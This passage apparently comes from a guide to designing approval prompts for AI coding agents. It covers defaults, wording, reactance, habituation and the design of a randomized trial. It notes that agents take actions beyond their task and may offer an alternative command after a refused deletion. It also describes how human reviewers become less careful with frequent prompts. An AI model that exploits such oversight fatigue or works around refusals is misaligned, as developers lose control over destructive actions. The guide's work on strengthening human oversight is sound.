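which gives *s* ≈ 9%. The same calculation favors dropping the default and keeping only the explanation once *s* reaches roughly 15%. Both thresholds are rough, because the differences of 2 or 3 points behind them could be chance. A safety default can also justify a higher threshold, since a developer who wrongly keeps prompts loses time, while one who wrongly drops them could lose files.

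A default may add little if people already expect it. Kleiman, Lynch and Leo (2022) found that, in a hypothetical scenario, a default significantly changed choices only when it went against people's expectations, perhaps because people learn nothing new from a default they expected. If developers expect an agent to ask before acting, turning prompts on by default may change few of their choices, but leaving them off could suggest that prompts are unnecessary.

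Defaults may also matter more when people are in a hurry. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Nudges for default decisions influenced by time constraints, study says* (2021) describes four experiments on donation and quotes one of the researchers saying that without time pressure "the default effect dissipates". Developers often see a setup screen just when they want to start work. If the team wants an active choice, it should highlight neither button. Similarly, pressing Enter on an approval prompt shouldn't approve a deletion.

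A default with an explanation is a reasonable starting point for new users of a coding agent. Existing users already have a preference, and the experiments on unwanted advice suggest that contradicting it is riskier. A team that adds prompts in an update could ask existing users once whether they want the prompts, instead of turning them on by default.

### How far the default is from what people would choose

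Defaults tend to attract people who would have chosen something similar anyway. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) tested this in *How to choose a default* with about 12,000 employees signing up for retirement plans. The website suggested saving 7% of salary, suggested 10%, or left the savings rate blank.

After 60 days, neither default had detectably changed the average savings rate. The estimated effect was a decrease of 0.02 percentage points for the 7% default and an increase of 0.08 for the 10% default. But each default led more people to save at exactly that rate. The 7% default attracted some people who would otherwise have saved more and some who would have saved less.

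Beshears and colleagues model the chance that a default influences someone as

[1 − *A*(*L*)] × (1 − |*D* − *L*| ÷ *R*)

where *D* is the default, *L* is what the person would have chosen without one, and *R* is how far the default's influence reaches. *A*(*L*) allows for the extra appeal of round numbers and is zero for other rates. The best fit was *R* = 1.5. A 7% default therefore has a 1 in 3 chance of influencing someone who would have chosen 6%, and no chance of influencing someone who would have chosen 4%. The real data showed some influence at longer distances, so the model is only approximate.

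A coding agent might be set to never ask for permission, to ask only before it deletes data or affects anything outside the project, or to ask before every command. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, 70% of users declined prompts when they had to choose. For those users, the middle option is the protective setting closest to what they chose, and under this model it is the one they are most likely to accept.

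Retirement savers who visit a website are already thinking about how much to save, which may be why these defaults were weak. A setting that people never notice can keep them much further from what they prefer. Approval prompts are hard to miss, so the retirement results are probably a better guide to prompts than to hidden settings.

An extreme default can also keep the wrong people on it. Desiraju describes a study in which employees started with an unusually high savings rate. About 60% moved to a lower one, but people with lower incomes were more likely to stay at the default. If a team makes its default very strict, experts may likewise switch away from it while beginners stay on a setting that suits them badly.

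### How often it interrupts

Prompts are most useful for actions that nobody can catch later. Wu and colleagues point out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A developer reviewing the code can still find a badly written function, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

Reviewers also seem to become less demanding with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But they may have learned to trust the agents for good reasons. The researchers also did not vary how many reviews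 each person did, so experience may not have caused the change.

Reducing the number of prompts does not guarantee that people will answer the rest more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who answered a prompt about every action. But their rate of blocking actions that went beyond the task was 20 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They didn't reliably save time either, counting the time they spent setting rules.

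These groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to make people stop paying attention. A team should cut routine prompts first and check that people still catch the dangerous actions.

### Whether it gives a reason

An explanation helps most when it tells people something they can use. In a third savings study by Desiraju and Dietvorst, tax rates were likely to rise for some participants and fall for others. When the default came with an explanation, 74% chose the better plan for their situation, compared with 62% when the default was unexplained and 63% when there was no default. Everyone had already read the facts needed to choose well, so the explanation seems to have helped people apply them.

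Another study found a larger benefit, but its comparison was less fair. People chose between two ten-question quizzes, labeled only A and B. One covered English vocabulary and grammar, the other the television series *Parks and Recreation*. The reason default recommended the English quiz to most people and the television quiz to people who knew the show well.

| Arrangement | Average score | Share who chose the television quiz | Their average score |
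|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 4.4 | 53% | 4.0 |
| Default without a reason | 4.5 | 15% | 3.7 |
| Reason default | 5.2 | 20% | 7.6 |

Only the default that came with a reason revealed what the television quiz was about. The study therefore shows the value of telling people what they are choosing, but it provides little evidence on whether an explanation helps when the options are already clear.

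In the last of the five studies in *Reason Defaults*, 889 people rated examples of reason defaults, unexplained defaults and active choice for decisions such as savings and internet cookies. They thought reason defaults made the options easiest to understand. They also thought reason defaults left people more autonomy than unexplained defaults, though less than active choice. But they were judging choices designed for other people, and none of the five studies measured anger or perceived threat to freedom.

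Giving a reason may not help if the reason is empty. Irrational Labs, a behavioral design firm, describes a Finnish trial in which teenagers got text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Adding "because your participation is precious" made no detectable difference to how long they wore it. Similarly, "We ask because your security matters" is unlikely to help a developer decide anything.

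Telling people that they can easily opt out may ease their concerns more than explaining why the policy is needed. In *Improving acceptability of nudges*, Yan and Yates (2019) asked people to rate policies that enrolled them automatically. For carbon offsets, people rated the restriction on their freedom at 2.5 out of 5 when the description stressed that opting out was easy, and 2.8 when it explained why the policy was needed. For organ donation, all the versions scored about 3, compared with 1.5 for an opt-in policy. The study didn't test automatic enrollment without an added message, so it can't show how much any message improved the ratings.

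A coding agent could explain its default like this: "The agent asks before it deletes data or changes anything outside this project, because those changes can be hard to undo. If you are working in a disposable copy, you may prefer to turn this off." The second sentence gives people using disposable copies a good reason to opt out, so a rise in opt-outs among them would be a success.

### How it is worded

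Polite wording reduces perceived threat, at least in hypothetical conversations. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine plans such as eating fast food against medical advice, and to tell a chatbot about them. The chatbot replied with a direct correction, a polite one, or one that seemed to let criticism slip before softening it. Each person had two conversations and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

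| Style | Perceived threat to freedom | Anger | Persuasiveness | Answers that described a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 11% |
| Polite | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 33% |
| Criticism that slips out | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 22% |

Some people reacted to the direct chatbot much as Brehm's theory predicts. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct".

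Some of the polite chatbot's messages also gave a reason or acknowledged the person's right to choose, so tone may not explain the whole difference. The analysis of changed plans treated each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. People also may not do what they say they would do after an imaginary conversation.

Some people found the polite chatbot bland, and a few found it patronizing, but they still reported giving it about as much attention as the other versions. For an approval prompt, neutral wording that states the danger is probably safer than elaborate courtesy, which could obscure it.

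### Reminding people that they are free to refuse

A common suggestion is to add "but you are free to refuse" to a request. *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* reports that Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies, with more than 22,000 people, found that the phrase doubled the chance that people would say yes.

Later evidence is mixed. According to Irrational Labs, two researchers in France did most of the early work, and some of their reports contained errors, so Farley and colleagues ran two field experiments in 2019. The share of people who agreed to fill in a questionnaire was 45% without the phrase and 76% with it. The share who agreed to lend their phone was 45% without the phrase and 95% with it.

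*The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and those averaged 0.11 (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.40). The researchers also estimated that studies of this kind should find a significant effect only about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. The technique may work, especially face to face, but the average effect is not reliable enough to base a design on.

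If the phrase "you are free to refuse" makes people more likely to say yes, adding it to a prompt that asks developers to approve an agent's action could increase approvals of dangerous commands. The phrase makes more sense on the screen that recommends keeping these approval prompts, where saying yes means more protection.

### Whether people can relax it narrowly

A developer who is tired of prompts about one folder shouldn't have to turn off every prompt. The team can offer a smaller exception, such as allowing deletions in that folder until the session ends. This restores some freedom and saves time while keeping the rest of the protection. No experiment here tests whether narrow exceptions reduce full opt-outs, but many developers say they want finer control.

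The exception should stay narrow because repeated approvals do not establish a stable preference. Yan cites tests with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. An exception limited to a specific action, place and end date is less likely to allow something the developer never considered.

In the group that set rules in Yan's experiment, 148 actions went ahead even though they exceeded the task. A person had approved 133 of them and only 15 ran automatically, which means broad rules were not the main problem. So a team can't rely on narrow exceptions alone, and the remaining prompts must also help people recognize a bad action.

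Refusals need similar precision. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting developers say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, a developer who refuses to let the agent delete a shared database may soon be shown a different command that would do the same thing.

### One prompt rewritten

Suppose an agent wants to delete a temporary build folder and a folder of shared data that has no backup.

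| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | "You must approve this command before continuing." | "This command deletes two folders. One, shared-data, is outside this project and has no backup." |
| Command | Shown alone | Shown below the explanation |
| Choices | "Approve" or "Always approve" | "Delete both", "Delete only the build folder" or "Don't delete" |
| Exception | "Always approve" covers all future deletions | "Allow deletions in the build folder until this session ends" |
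| Refusal | Closes the prompt | Offers "Don't touch shared-data in this task" |

The new version describes what will happen, so the developer doesn't have to work it out from the command. This isn't always possible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, which could contain any code. In that case, the prompt should state that the effects are unknown and suggest running the script in a sandbox.

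The rewritten prompt should appear only for actions like this one, to limit habituation. If a classifier already handles routine actions, the prompt can appear only for those it refers to a person.

### Setting up the trial

A trial can separate reactance from the burden of frequent prompts by varying wording and frequency independently. The team randomly assigns users to five groups.

| Arm | Starting setting | Wording | Frequency |
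|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts on | Neutral | Low |
| 2 | Prompts on | Commanding | Low |
| 3 | Prompts on | Neutral | High |
| 4 | Prompts on | Commanding | High |
| 5 | User must choose prompts or no prompts | Neutral | Low, if the user chooses prompts |

The two wordings should differ only in tone, so the rewritten prompt above would not work as the neutral version. The commanding version could read "You must approve or reject this command before the agent continues", and the neutral version "The agent will continue after you approve or reject this command".

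In every arm, the agent asks about dangerous actions, meaning deletions and effects outside the project. In the high-frequency arms, it also asks about routine commands. Opting out should take the same number of clicks in every arm. The team should analyze new and existing users separately, because existing users may feel they are losing a freedom.

The team should then measure five things:

- **Perceived threat:** Dillard and Shen's four items, given to a random sample of users after their first few prompts.
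- **Anger:** Dillard and Shen's four anger ratings, from the same users.
- **Opt-outs:** the share who turn prompts off, with the date and the number of prompts they had seen. Narrow exceptions should be counted separately.
- **Returns:** the share of those who opted out and later turned prompts back on.
- **Harmful actions approved:** the share of dangerous commands that people allowed, plus any that ran without a prompt.

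The last measure must include people who opted out. Otherwise, an arm could look safe because its least careful users had opted out. Real harm may be too rare to compare between arms, so the team could ask volunteers to agree to be shown occasional test commands that look dangerous but never run.

Sixty days is a reasonable length for the main comparison. Beshears and colleagues chose that period for retirement savings because a shorter one could miss people who change their minds, and a longer one would include more unrelated events. A coding-agent team should also look at the first day, when reactance would be easiest to distinguish from the effects of repeated prompts.

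### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More opt-outs with commanding wording at the same frequency, along with higher perceived threat | Reactance |
| More opt-outs with commanding wording, but no increase in perceived threat | Dislike of the tone, or distrust |
| More opt-outs with frequent prompts and the same wording, while people still catch dangerous actions | Lost time |
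| Faster answers and more dangerous approvals with frequent prompts | Habituation |
| Commanding wording does more damage when prompts are frequent | Irritation that builds up |
| Fewer people have prompts in arm 1 than in arm 5 | Backfire, whatever the cause |

The team should decide in advance what results would make it change the default. *Designing plant-based defaults to maximize uptake while minimizing reactance* (2026), a plan for a trial of catering menus, does this well. For each version of the menu, it sets a minimum increase in plant-based orders and a maximum share of dissatisfied diners. A version that exceeds that maximum fails, no matter how many people order the plant-based meal.

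That trial measures reactance by dissatisfaction with the meal, but diners may just dislike tofu. A coding-agent team should set separate limits for perceived threat and harmful approvals. It might require that at least as many people keep prompts as choose them in arm 5, and that dangerous approvals do not increase.

### How many users it takes

Small differences in opt-out rates require large trials. Suppose 25% of users opt out with neutral wording, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 27% with commanding wording, using the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each arm is

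(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.73) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,500

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much individual results vary. The last part is the difference squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of users needed. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 users per arm, while detecting a rise from 25% to 26% takes about 30,000.

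With 7,500 users in each of five arms, the trial needs 37,500 users. But each wording appears in two arms, which the team can combine to estimate that wording's average effect. About 3,750 users in each of the first four arms would then be enough to detect a difference of two points. Testing whether commanding wording does two points more damage when prompts are frequent takes about 15,000 users per arm.

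If colleagues share settings or advice, the team should assign whole workplaces to one arm, which requires more people. For example, with ten developers per workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' decisions, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 10,900 developers per arm.

Measuring anger takes far fewer users than measuring opt-outs. If commanding wording has the average effect found in the meta-analysis (*r* = .21), about 85 survey answers for each version would be enough to detect it. Software prompts are usually milder than the messages in those experiments, and detecting an effect half as large would take about 340 answers for each version. A team with too few users to study opt-outs can still learn whether its wording annoys people, though not whether the annoyance makes them leave.

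### Common misreadings

A team can't work out an opt-out rate from forum complaints, as the protests over Windows Vista's prompts showed. If 300 of a million users post angry messages, that is 0.03%, but others may be just as angry and never post. Complaints can still help the team find problems to test, such as a prompt that appears twice for the same command.

A high opt-out rate does not prove backfire, and anger alone does not prove reactance. Several other mistakes are also common:

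| Misreading | Why it is wrong | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost everyone kept the default, so they like it" | They may not have noticed it, or may approve everything | Harmful actions approved, and survey answers |
| "People who kept prompts had fewer accidents, so prompts work" | Careful people may be more likely to keep them | Accidents among everyone assigned to each arm |
| "We found no significant difference, so wording doesn't matter" | The trial may have been too small | The confidence interval |
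| "Opt-outs rose after the update, so the new wording is to blame" | The update may also have changed frequency or attracted attention | Users randomly assigned to the old wording at the same time |

A team can also get a false positive by checking the results every day and stopping as soon as a difference becomes statistically significant. Each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to look like a real effect. The team should fix the end date before it starts, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. It can still stop early if one arm proves dangerous, provided it set the threshold for harm in advance.
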